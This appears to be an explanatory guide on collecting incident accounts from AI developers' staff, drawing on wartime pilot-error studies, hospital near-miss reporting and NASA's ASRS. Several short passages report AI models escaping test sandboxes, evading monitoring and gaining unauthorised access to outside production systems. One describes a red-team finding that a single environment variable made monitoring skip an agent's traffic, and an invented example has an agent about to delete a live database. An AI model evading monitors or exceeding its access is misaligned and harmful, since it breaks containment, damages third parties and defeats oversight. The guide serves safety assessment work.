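# Collecting incident accounts from the staff of AI developers

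## What incident accounts are and what AI developers' staff can add

An incident account is a first-hand description of something that went wrong or nearly did. Psychologists working for the US Army Air Forces collected such accounts on a large scale in the 1940s, and people in medicine and software operations have since developed their own ways of collecting them. The practice is newer at companies that build large AI systems, where engineers and researchers see failures, near misses and workarounds that no log or formal report records. Outside assessors have recently begun to ask for access to these staff.

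An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the work around it, caused harm or could have caused it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally exploited a weakness in their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them), evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a person's action or luck. In an invented example, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) is clearing old test data at a developer and writes a command that would delete a live customer database. The engineer in charge happens to have the window open and stops the run. Nothing is lost, and the only trace is a log line reading "run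 cancelled by user".

An account is a person's own description, spoken or written, of a specific event they took part in or witnessed. In the invented case, it would be the engineer's description of what the agent was doing that afternoon, what she saw, and when she stopped it. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do or notice but have not written down and may not mention unless asked. Perhaps the engineer had the window open because she has learned that agents go wrong late in this kind of job, and she may never have thought of that as information.

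"Our agents have too many permissions" is an opinion about safety, not an incident account. It may well be right, but it has no date or sequence of events, and nobody can check it against a log. A collector who hears it can ask when it last mattered, and may get an account in reply. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it, in order to get them to act. An incident account doesn't have to involve wrongdoing, and in many near misses everyone was doing their job. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may tell visiting assessors about concerns they have never raised with management, so a collector should decide beforehand what to do if an interview about an incident turns into a whistleblowing disclosure.

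### What accounts revealed about "pilot error"

In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, of the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio, analysed 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls. They worked from interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022). They described their procedure in a companion report on 270 errors in reading instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947).

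Fitts and Jones tried out different questions and settled on seven. The question about instruments began "Describe in detail some error which you have made" and allowed the pilot to describe instead an error he had seen someone else make. Fifty pilots answered all seven questions in individual interviews, after receiving the list a day or so ahead. The interviewers recorded every word on a wire recorder and spoke only to ask for more detail when an account was unclear or thin. Another fifty pilots answered in groups of five to ten. The team also handed out a printed form with three of the questions and received 524 completed forms. Every report was anonymous, and Fitts and Jones accepted only detailed, factual descriptions from the pilot who made the error or from an eyewitness.

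An undated newspaper story, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, gives the most accessible breakdown of the errors with controls. It describes an Air Force study of flyers' experiences since the war, which is very probably Fitts and Jones's, though the story mentions neither them nor the number 460. Half of the errors were substitutions, in which the pilot worked the wrong control, for instance by lowering the wing flaps instead of the landing gear. Mix-ups between flaps and landing gear accounted for one error in eight. In nearly a fifth of cases the pilot moved the right control too far, too little or too slowly, and in nearly another fifth he forgot to do something. In the remainder he moved a control the wrong way, moved it by accident or could not reach it.

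These proportions suggest that the cockpit's design contributed to the errors. In most aircraft of the time, the flap and wheel controls were in the same area, sometimes had the same shape, and were both used during takeoff and landing. Carelessness should produce mistakes across many controls, so when many pilots make the same mistake with the same two levers, the levers are the obvious thing to examine.

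The accounts of instrument errors support the same point and are better documented. Thirty-six pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, which made up 13% of all the instrument errors. To read the dial, they had to distinguish about 2,000 intervals using three pointers. The person who erred was flying as first pilot in 125 of the 270 cases, so these were not just beginners' mistakes, and the errors occurred in 34 types of aircraft. Fitts and Jones concluded that no class of pilot or level of experience was immune, and that proper design should eliminate most such errors.

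The Aero Medical Laboratory report says, however, that the study began by assuming that many "pilot errors" were really due to instrument design. The accounts therefore illustrate that explanation with specific cases but do not test it against a rival. They also give no error rates. Only 187 of the 524 forms described an instrument error, a much lower yield than for the question about controls, and Fitts and Jones could not tell whether pilots made fewer such errors or just failed to notice and remember them. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) treated surveys of this kind as a way to find and define problems, with controlled experiments to follow. A colleague, Walter Grether, followed up on the altimeter in a separate study comparing alternative dials.

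The accounts changed the list of things that somebody could fix, but the design explanation did not remove the case for training. Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, wanted both standardised cockpits and better-trained pilots.

The formal technique came from the same wartime aviation psychology programme. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* recounts that John Flanagan, who had to improve flight training, bombing missions and combat leadership, systematically asked trainees and combat veterans to describe events exactly. Flanagan (1954) gave the procedure its standard form in *The critical incident technique*, though Fitts was already using the name for the survey of pilots five years earlier.

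*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the old questions to flying, driving and using computers. The categories for control errors applied well to the other machines, and drivers and computer users made very similar errors. The categories for instrument errors applied less well. A collector at an AI developer can therefore borrow the way of asking with some confidence, but will probably need to build new categories from the answers.

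### What staff know that the records miss

AI developers keep far more records than the air force did in 1947. They have transcripts (the text of what a model received, wrote and did), tickets (entries in the system where teams log faults and tasks) and dashboards that display measurements as they come in. These records are usually better than anyone's memory for establishing what a system did. Staff can add why a person acted as they did. In one of the 1947 accounts, the pilot of a B-17 in a steep climb glanced at the airspeed indicator, read 90 miles per hour, and shoved the nose down hard enough to strain the aircraft and crew. The true speed was 190, but the hundreds appeared in a small window in the dial. A perfect record of the aircraft's movements would have shown the violent manoeuvre but not the misreading that caused it.

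The first thing missing from a record is what people expected to happen. In another account, the captain of a B-25 let his copilot fly the descent on a very dark night. "At 1,000 feet above the ground, I expected him to level off," he wrote. The copilot, who had misread the altimeter, kept descending until the captain took over. The event counts as a near miss only because of what the captain expected, and only he could report that. Similarly, a web request in an agent's transcript looks ordinary until someone explains that the test environment should have had no internet connection. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents of roughly this kind, which it had not noticed at first. Models undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured environments and gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations.

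Staff can also describe what they nearly did. Suppose an engineer was about to grant an agent wider permissions to unblock a late job, but held off because a colleague asked an unrelated question. No system would log the permissions the engineer almost granted, even though the same pressure to grant them will come up again.

Ignored warnings and safeguards that exist only on paper leave misleading records. In one hypothetical case, a team has learned that a certain alert is nearly always false, so its members acknowledge it without reading it, and the dashboard shows every alert as acknowledged. In another, a policy requires a second person to approve a risky run. The log lists a second name each time, but only the two people involved know that the second approves everything within seconds. People rarely volunteer such things because they see them as the normal way to work. The Mobility Forum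 describes the lesson of the 1947 study similarly, as a discrepancy between how people assumed others' work should be done and how those others actually did it.

Staff accounts also have gaps, because staff can recount only what they witnessed, and much of what agents do happens without a human watching. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Interviews could not have replaced reading that material, but the investigators did need people to explain how the datasets they had were produced, and they went on to request a fuller set of transcripts.

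### The case for outside access to staff

That investigation was an embedded assessment, in which outside assessors get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, have made the most detailed argument for giving assessors access to staff.

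They distinguish three channels of evidence (infrastructure, personnel and documents) and expect most assessments to need all three, so that assessors can check one against another. Access to personnel includes interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, attendance at meetings and access to internal messaging channels. They see its main benefit as knowledge that formal documents are unlikely to capture, including where staff see gaps in the safety systems. Assessors can also compare the official version with what employees have experienced, which makes it harder to withhold important information. In interviews, assessors can follow up surprising answers immediately. In meetings, they can watch how people decide about deployment or escalation and see whether that matches the written process.

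The argument is plausible, but there is still little evidence for it. The most striking discovery so far came from testing a system rather than questioning staff. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found that changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) relabelled an agent's traffic so that monitoring skipped it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An engineer who had built that part might have mentioned it if asked, or might never have seen it as a flaw; the pilot does not show which. Questioning has produced smaller gains, including unpublished information that four developers gave in response to a METR questionnaire.

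Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that interviews and demonstrations take staff time. They also note that the developer loses some control over what is disclosed, because an employee may accidentally reveal something sensitive or outside the agreed scope, and a messaging channel can mix safety matters with personal information and company strategy. Employees may also censor themselves when an assessor is present, or move sensitive conversations to places the assessor cannot see.

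For anyone collecting accounts, self-censorship is the worst of these, because it makes the evidence poorer without leaving any sign. A company can budget for the hours, and confidentiality agreements and redaction can limit the leaks.

### Who collects accounts, and for what

An outside assessor, the employer, an academic, a regulator or a journalist might each interview the engineer who stopped the agent in the invented case above, and each would want something different from her.

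| Collector | Wants to establish | Likely question to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | How to prevent a repeat | Why could the agent delete that database at all? |
| Outside assessor | Whether the developer's safety claims hold | How often do people stop runs by hand, and who counts it? |
| Academic | A pattern that holds beyond one company | What did you notice first, and what did you make of it? |
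| Regulator | Whether the company met its duties | When did you know, and whom did you tell? |
| Journalist | What the public ought to know | Did the company tell the customer? |

The employer can ask engineers about anything, including confidential work, but it also decides whether to promote them. The air force was in the same position with its pilots in 1947, which may be why their reports were anonymous. Psychologists at about ten universities also helped Fitts and Jones by gathering replies from former pilots, who no longer had a commanding officer to worry about.

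Assessors also have to keep forecasts separate from accounts of past events. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether current methods for keeping models aligned will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. The answers are worth having, but an assessor who files them with incident accounts will end up treating opinions as observations.

For now, regulators mostly receive documents. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to summarize for the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The companies write these summaries, which are unlikely to mention the events of the engineer's afternoon. A journalist might well hear about those events but has little use for a dull near miss, even though many near misses like it together revealed the altimeter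 problem.

The work follows the same order whoever does it: choose the incidents and the people, protect those people, ask, check what they tell you, combine the accounts, and use the result. Protection has to come before the first question because a promise made after someone has spoken does little to reassure them. Checking comes before combining because five accounts that all go back to one team meeting are closer to one account than to five. One step can also make another harder. Anonymity presumably got Fitts and Jones franker accounts, but it left them few ways to check those accounts beyond requiring eyewitnesses and detail. They did reach the last step, ending their report by asking the laboratories responsible for the instruments to review ten specific suggestions for changing them.

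## Choosing which incidents and which people to ask about

Before the first interview, a collector has to decide what safety question to investigate, what counts as an incident, what period to cover, whom to interview and how many interviews to hold. The safety question comes first because the other choices depend on it. A collector who asks "How do agents come to issue destructive commands on live systems, and what stops them?" can start with the teams that give agents access to live systems, whereas "Are our agents safe?" is too broad to help in choosing whom to interview. Near misses are as valuable as accidents for answering the more specific question, because they are cases in which something stopped the command.

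### The criterion and the time window

For that question, an incident might be any time an agent issued, or was about to issue, a command that would have deleted or changed live data without approval, whether or not the command ran. The engineer in the earlier invented case, who stopped an agent before it deleted a customer database, can tell at once that this incident qualifies. If a collector instead asked her for "a serious safety incident", she might well say she had none, because the database survived.

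"Safety" is too vague a criterion for choosing incidents. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who build software on top of AI models and opened with a broad question about AI safety. One developer took it to mean answers that break local laws or offend people. Another thought mainly of privacy and hallucination (fluent output with no basis in fact). A third listed stolen data, racist output and bugs copied from a model's code, among other things. That range was useful to Gao and colleagues, who wanted to know what developers worry about. But it would be a problem for a collector who wants to compare incidents across teams, because people would be answering different questions.

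A long time window catches more incidents, but memories fade and systems change, so an account from two models ago may describe a weakness that no longer exists. A short window can close before anyone has found the latest failures. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as one that retrieves documents and another that writes answers from them. Failures that set off no alarm took 4.2 days to find on average, and one lasted nine days until a user complained. For incidents like these, it is safer to end the window two or three weeks before the interviews than on the day itself. It also helps to start the window at an event that staff can date, such as a model release.

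### Which roles to include

People in different jobs see different failures. The table gives reasonable expectations rather than measurements, and a collector should revise them after the first few interviews.

| Role | Likely to have seen | Likely to have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Runs that went wrong, faulty data, models that learned to game their scoring | What happened to customers |
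| Evaluation | Strange behaviour in tests, tests that broke or that someone skipped | Whether anyone acted on the results |
| Infrastructure | Excess permissions, gaps in containment and monitoring | Why a model acted as it did |
| On-call (taking turns to answer alerts) | Night-time fixes, false alarms, alerts that people ignore | Failures that set off no alert |
| Product | Customer complaints, pressure to release | Problems fixed before release |
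| Contractors | Large numbers of bad outputs, unclear instructions | What the developer did with their warnings |
| Leavers | Any of the above, including arguments about it | Everything since they left |

Without a plan, a collector tends to get the people who are easiest to reach. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, recruited 20 builders of software engineering agents through personal networks, conferences, LinkedIn and referrals. Fifteen worked at big technology companies, which the researchers favoured as early adopters. Twelve were applied scientists, five were managers and three were infrastructure engineers, and only three had less than two years' experience. This group was well placed to describe how companies build agents, but it would have too few junior staff for a study of incidents, and it had no places reserved for on-call engineers,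 contractors or former employees.

The shortage of junior staff matters because younger and less experienced nurses are less likely to report errors, according to the hospital review *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors*. If AI developers are similar, a call for volunteers will mostly bring in senior people. It's better to draw names at random from the staff list within each role and team, and to keep managers from nominating anyone. Contractors and former staff will need separate lists. Former staff have less to fear from their old managers, but those who left after a dispute may be especially keen to talk, so a collector should also approach people who left for ordinary reasons.

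### The most memorable, the most recent, or one from the logs

Once the people are chosen, the collector can let them pick an incident, ask for the latest one, or bring one along.

Asking for the most memorable incident usually produces a detailed account of something unusual, and asking for "any incident" may produce much the same. In *The least likely of times*, Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) asked some people to recall an instance of an event and others to recall an atypical instance. Both groups recalled equally atypical ones. PsyBlog's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias* describes one of the experiments, in which 62 subway passengers recalled missing a train. Passengers who could choose any occasion described times that were as unpleasant as the ones described by passengers asked for their worst.

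Only the people who chose freely which memory to recall made extreme forecasts of how they would feel next time. According to the British Psychological Society, the others seemed to allow for having picked an extreme example. Missing a train is very different from a near miss with an AI agent, so the effect may not be the same size. Still, a collector who is going to hear extreme cases anyway should ask for them openly and label them as extreme. This approach misses routine incidents, such as an alert that everyone acknowledges without reading.

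Asking for the most recent incident brings in more routine incidents and misses rare types, since whatever happened last is likely to be something that happens often. It also collects one incident from each person regardless of how many they have had, so an engineer who stops an agent every week counts the same as one who has done it once. The latest incident may also still be under investigation, and the person may not be free to discuss it.

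The collector can also use logs to choose which incidents to ask about. In the invented case, the collector could pull every entry reading "run cancelled by user" from the past three months, draw 20 at random and ask the people involved what happened. The selection doesn't depend on what staff remember or are willing to bring up, so this is the only one of the three approaches that can support a count of incidents. Many entries will be dull, and people may have forgotten them. Logs also omit anything that no system recorded, such as permissions an engineer nearly granted.

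Interviews can find the same types of failure as a search of records. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* compared staff interviews with a more laborious review of records in a hospital that had introduced electronic prescribing, and both turned up the same types of medication error. The agreement concerns types of error, not how often each one occurs. When discussing the system's benefits and drawbacks, many staff described errors that "could" or "might" happen, or other people's near misses. Those are useful leads, but a collector needs to find someone who was there before treating them as accounts.

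A sensible compromise is to ask each person about three incidents: one from the logs, their most recent one, and one they choose themselves, and to analyse the three sets separately. Only the incidents from the logs can be used to estimate frequency.

### How incidents drop out

Selection bias is the distortion that results when the events or people that reach the collector differ from those that do not. An incident is collected only if someone notices it, recognises it as relevant, remembers it and offers it, and the collector accepts it. As an invented example, suppose 100 near misses occur. Staff notice 60, recognise 30 as relevant, remember 15 and offer 10, and the collector accepts 5. Although no stage loses more than half, 95 of the 100 incidents are lost. The remaining five are unlikely to be typical, because most stages favour incidents that were dramatic or did visible harm.

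In 51% of Paul and Nandy's incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. These silent failures took days to find, while crashes took an average of 12 minutes. These figures cover only failures that somebody eventually found, so silent failures probably make up more than 51% of all failures.

The scoping review *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* includes a study of 12 clinicians at an Australian regional hospital. All of them thought that staff underreported near misses, and some did not believe near misses were errors at all. They decided whether to file a report based on how serious the error was. Lee (2021), in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, interviewed nine nurses and found that poor awareness of near misses and confusion about the reporting system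 contributed to nurses not reporting them. These are small studies from another profession, but they support using a criterion that staff will recognise, one that describes the event without words like "error".

**Remembered.** The missed trains illustrate the problem here, since the occasions that came to mind were unusually bad ones.

People who work with AI also leave things out of what they give researchers, as a productivity experiment showed. METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part, and METR thinks cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an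 hour made the selection bias worse.

Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR estimated a speed-up of 18% for developers who had taken part in its earlier study and 4% for new recruits, with margins of error that included no speed-up, and concluded that the true effect was probably larger. METR thinks that only a minority of tasks were withheld, which is a separate figure from the percentage of developers who withheld any. These developers were avoiding tedium, whereas someone describing their own near miss may have stronger reasons to hold back, such as embarrassment or fear of reprisal. METR learned about the missing tasks by asking developers, and a collector can likewise ask each person what kinds of incident they left out and why.

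Paul and Nandy took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a few companies. They accepted an incident only if it involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented root cause, and either affected users visibly or triggered an on-call page (an urgent call to the engineer on duty). A near miss therefore needed both a page and a documented cause. The engineer's stopped agent would not qualify, because no user noticed, no page went out and nobody wrote up a cause. These rules make sense for a study of causes, but they exclude most near misses, so the corpus cannot show how often staff catch a failure in time.

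The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems, filters incidents differently. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) explain that anyone can submit an incident with supporting sources, mostly news stories, and that editors then review it. They found 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025. An incident known only inside the company is unlikely to be included.

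An interviewer can also filter out topics without meaning to. When developers brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, Gao and colleagues steered them back to concrete technical failures, and disclosed this in their paper. Every collector should disclose such steering, because readers might otherwise think the developers weren't concerned about those subjects.

### Three views of AI failures

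Gao and colleagues' study is also unusual in letting readers compare sources. They interviewed 16 developers, then surveyed 86 practitioners and sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the types of failure they had identified from the interviews.

| Type of failure | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey (1 to 5) | Share of database incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
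| Unreliable or fragile models | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Poor data management | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

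The biggest differences concern data. Half the interviewees raised leaks of private data, but only 2.1% of the database incidents involved them. Survey respondents gave their highest rating to problems in fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a model to a task), which account for 7.6% of the database incidents. Gao and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the database's focus on what users experience. A journalist can see a biased answer but usually not the training examples behind it, so a developer may describe as bad data the same failure that the database lists as bad output.

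Gao and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that developers pay too little attention to misuse. Few interviewees raised it, and irresponsible use got the lowest survey score, but that score was still 4.21 out of 5, and 81% of respondents called irresponsible use very or extremely important. The interviews and survey measured concern, while the database counts events, and people can reasonably worry most about something that seldom happens.

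These figures also come from a selected group of people. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, arranged interviews with 17 and met 13. They added five people from their own network and dropped two participants whose answers were not useful. The survey questions and the database categories both came from these interviews, so a type of failure that no interviewee mentioned had no category of its own in either. The three sources are therefore less independent than they seem. A collector making the same comparison should have someone who has not read any interviews sort part of the database.

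### Why the safer team may file more reports

Report counts are especially misleading when a collector uses them to rank teams. If team A has 20 near misses and reports 20% of them, while team B has 10 and reports 80%, team A files 4 reports and team B files 8. Team B then looks twice as dangerous as team A, even though it had half as many near misses.

Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in a 1996 study of drug errors in hospitals, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. She expected better-led units to make fewer errors. Over six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading charts daily, visiting the units and taking confidential written reports. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand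 patient days, and the rates were higher where staff thought better of their nurse manager. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings of the units matched exactly.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors. Differences in how ill the patients were did not account for the pattern. The best evidence for her explanation comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found. If the well-led units had made more errors, the correlation should have been similar for both groups. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and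 his ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit.

The evidence is limited because the study covered only eight units. A direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust ranking units by the number of errors they report, but it does not establish that open units are safer.

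In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson says the differences appeared between units of the same hospital and were specific to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people. A collector therefore can't assume that one frank team at an AI developer represents the company, and should include several teams with different managers.

A collector can sometimes correct for willingness to report. In the invented case, the collector could draw 5 near misses from each team's logs and check how many the team had reported. If team A had reported 1 and team B had reported 4, their reporting rates would be 20% and 80%. Dividing the 4 and 8 reports by those rates gives the true totals of 20 and 10. The correction works only if teams report near misses that appear in the logs about as often as those that don't.

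### How many interviews are enough

The number of interviews depends on how rare a failure the collector needs to hear about. Let p be the share of people who would describe a certain type of failure if interviewed. One interview misses that type with probability 1 − p, and n interviews all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person describes it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

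| Share who would describe it (p) | Chance that 20 interviews catch it | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

The share p covers only people who would speak up. If 5% of staff have seen a failure but half of them would keep quiet, p falls to 2.5% and the chance of hearing about it in 20 interviews falls from 64% to 40%. The formula also assumes that each interview is an independent random draw from a large group. Members of one team often know about the same incidents, so 20 interviews in two teams will usually reveal less than 20 spread over ten. In a small group, the formula underestimates the chance. If two people in a group of 40 know about a failure and would describe it, interviewing 20 of the 40 at random gives a 76% chance of reaching at least one of them.

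Nobody is likely to conduct 299 interviews to find one rare failure, but a collector can interview a group in which p is higher. A failure that 1% of the company could describe might be familiar to 10% of the infrastructure team, and 29 interviews with that team would give a 95% chance of hearing about it.

Researchers often stop for a different reason, called saturation, which means that further interviews no longer produce new themes. Lyu and colleagues judged that they were close to saturation after 18 interviews, did two more that yielded no major new findings, and stopped. Two interviews are a weak test for anything rare. If 5% of builders could describe a certain failure, there is a 90% chance that neither of two interviewees could. If 20% could describe it, the chance is still 64%.

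Lyu and colleagues wanted to know how people generally build agents and what commonly gets in their way, and 20 interviews are very likely to catch anything a fifth of builders would mention. They also surveyed 80 more practitioners, and between 71% and 95% agreed with each of the five changes in working practice that the interviews had suggested. However, respondents mostly rated statements the researchers had already written, so the survey was much better suited to confirming findings than to revealing ones the interviews had missed.

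Gao and colleagues tracked saturation more formally, by counting new subthemes after each interview. They interviewed five more people after the thirteenth participant and found no new subthemes. But if 5% of developers could describe a type of failure, five interviews would still have a 77% chance of missing it.

A collector of incident accounts would do better to decide in advance the smallest proportion of staff (p) that matters, and to report the chance of hearing about a failure that this proportion would describe. "We had a 64% chance of hearing about any failure that 5% of staff would describe" is more informative than a claim of saturation, provided the people were chosen more or less at random.

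### Estimating how many incidents nobody mentioned

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing from two overlapping lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what fraction of a second catch carries marks. For incidents, one list might come from staff and the other from tickets. If the lists contain n1 and n2 incidents and m incidents appear in both, the estimated total is:

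N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff describe 30 incidents, the tickets record 40, and 12 are in both. Staff described 12 of the 40 ticketed incidents, or 30%. If they described the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 8 matches instead of 12, the estimate would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75. A collector who doesn't notice that an account and a ticket describe the same event will count too few matches and overestimate the total.

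The formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, which is seldom true. An outage that wakes six engineers gets a ticket and is remembered, but a command that someone quietly cancels may be neither recorded nor remembered. Conspicuous incidents increase the overlap between the lists, which makes staff seem to have described a larger share of all incidents than they have, so the estimated total is too low.

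The same invented numbers can also arise when the total is larger. Suppose there were 140 incidents, 40 of them conspicuous and 100 quiet. Staff describe 20 conspicuous incidents and 10 quiet ones, and the tickets contain 20 of each. If the lists are independent within each group, they share 10 conspicuous incidents and 2 quiet ones. The collector again sees lists of 30 and 40 with 12 in common and again estimates 100 incidents, but 82 are missing from both lists, not the 42 that the estimate implies.

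Estimating the two groups separately fixes the error in this example, since 20 × 20 / 10 gives 40 conspicuous incidents and 10 × 20 / 2 gives 100 quiet ones. In practice, the estimate for quiet incidents would be very uncertain because it depends on just two matches. Separate estimates also can't count failures that nobody has noticed, since those can't appear on either list.

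## Protecting the people who speak

Drawing names at random gives a collector a fair sample only if the people drawn are willing to talk, and staff at an AI developer have good reasons to keep quiet. An employer might discipline an engineer for the mistake she describes, or for describing it to an outsider. If she loses her job, she may also lose her unvested shares. Her confidentiality agreement may cover most of what the collector wants to know. In a lawsuit, a court can order the company or the collector to hand over interview notes, through a process called discovery. Colleagues may resent her for exposing their part in the incident. Leaving her name out does little to protect her if she was the only member of a six-person team on duty at the time.

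Under OpenAI's earlier exit terms, former employees could lose even shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms in 2024, after press reports about them.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses why employees might withhold or alter what they tell outside reviewers. Some fear retaliation from managers or peers, and some think that speaking up will change nothing. Others want to protect their high pay, or work in a team with an unspoken agreement to stay silent. Legal worries can also deter them, because a record showing that a company knew about a danger and did nothing could help establish negligence in court, and employees may fear breaching their own contracts.

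Homewood and colleagues draw on research into auditing and whistleblowing in other industries, so they can't say how common each motive is at AI developers. One study they cite found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. They suggest a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. If so, an engineer whose account might delay a release would be risking her colleagues' money as well as her own.

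Homewood and colleagues propose remedies that include anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear advice on what confidentiality agreements cover. They also suggest bonuses for complying with safety rules and penalties for breaking them. Penalties could make accounts harder to collect, because an engineer who would lose money for skipping a check has another reason not to mention it.

### How NASA protects pilots who report

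The best-known system for protecting people who report their own mistakes began after the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

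The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more if someone other than the regulator received the reports, and chose the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA doesn't let its ASRS analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

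NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report. The top of the form is a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine reports about the same event, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then removes all identifying details, posts the strip back to the reporter as a receipt, and destroys the original report. NASA (2021) says that identifying details must be removed case by case by people with operational expertise, since an outsider might not realise which details could identify someone.

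This order of events solves a common problem with anonymous reports, that nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions. NASA keeps the reporter's name only until it has finished asking questions, so it has no name to reveal afterwards. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to seek identifying information from NASA and states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

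Reporters also get some protection from penalties. Even if the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not fine him or suspend his licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found him in violation in the previous five years; and
- he can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

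The returned strip is his proof. The FAA can still record the violation and act on anything it learns from another source.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using ASRS. A controller had told him to stay out of restricted airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and he thought he had clearance to enter. He flew through a corner of the airspace. Nothing happened, but another pilot could easily make the same mistake in more dangerous conditions. He writes that he reported it because ASRS "offered a credible place to tell the truth".

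The protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. Both kinds of report keep the reporter's name. Pilots can find this out before they write anything, which is as important as the choice of which reports are protected.

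NASA publishes reports without names in a public database and excerpts them in a monthly newsletter. It also alerts whoever can fix a hazard. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about confusing markings by promising to enlarge and move a painted X. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that NASA does not verify the reports, so whoever receives an alert has to investigate.

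Reports to NASA averaged about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The increase would be hard to explain if pilots thought NASA leaked names, though trust alone doesn't account for it, because filing is now electronic and airlines can transfer reports from their own systems.

### How much of this AI developers could copy

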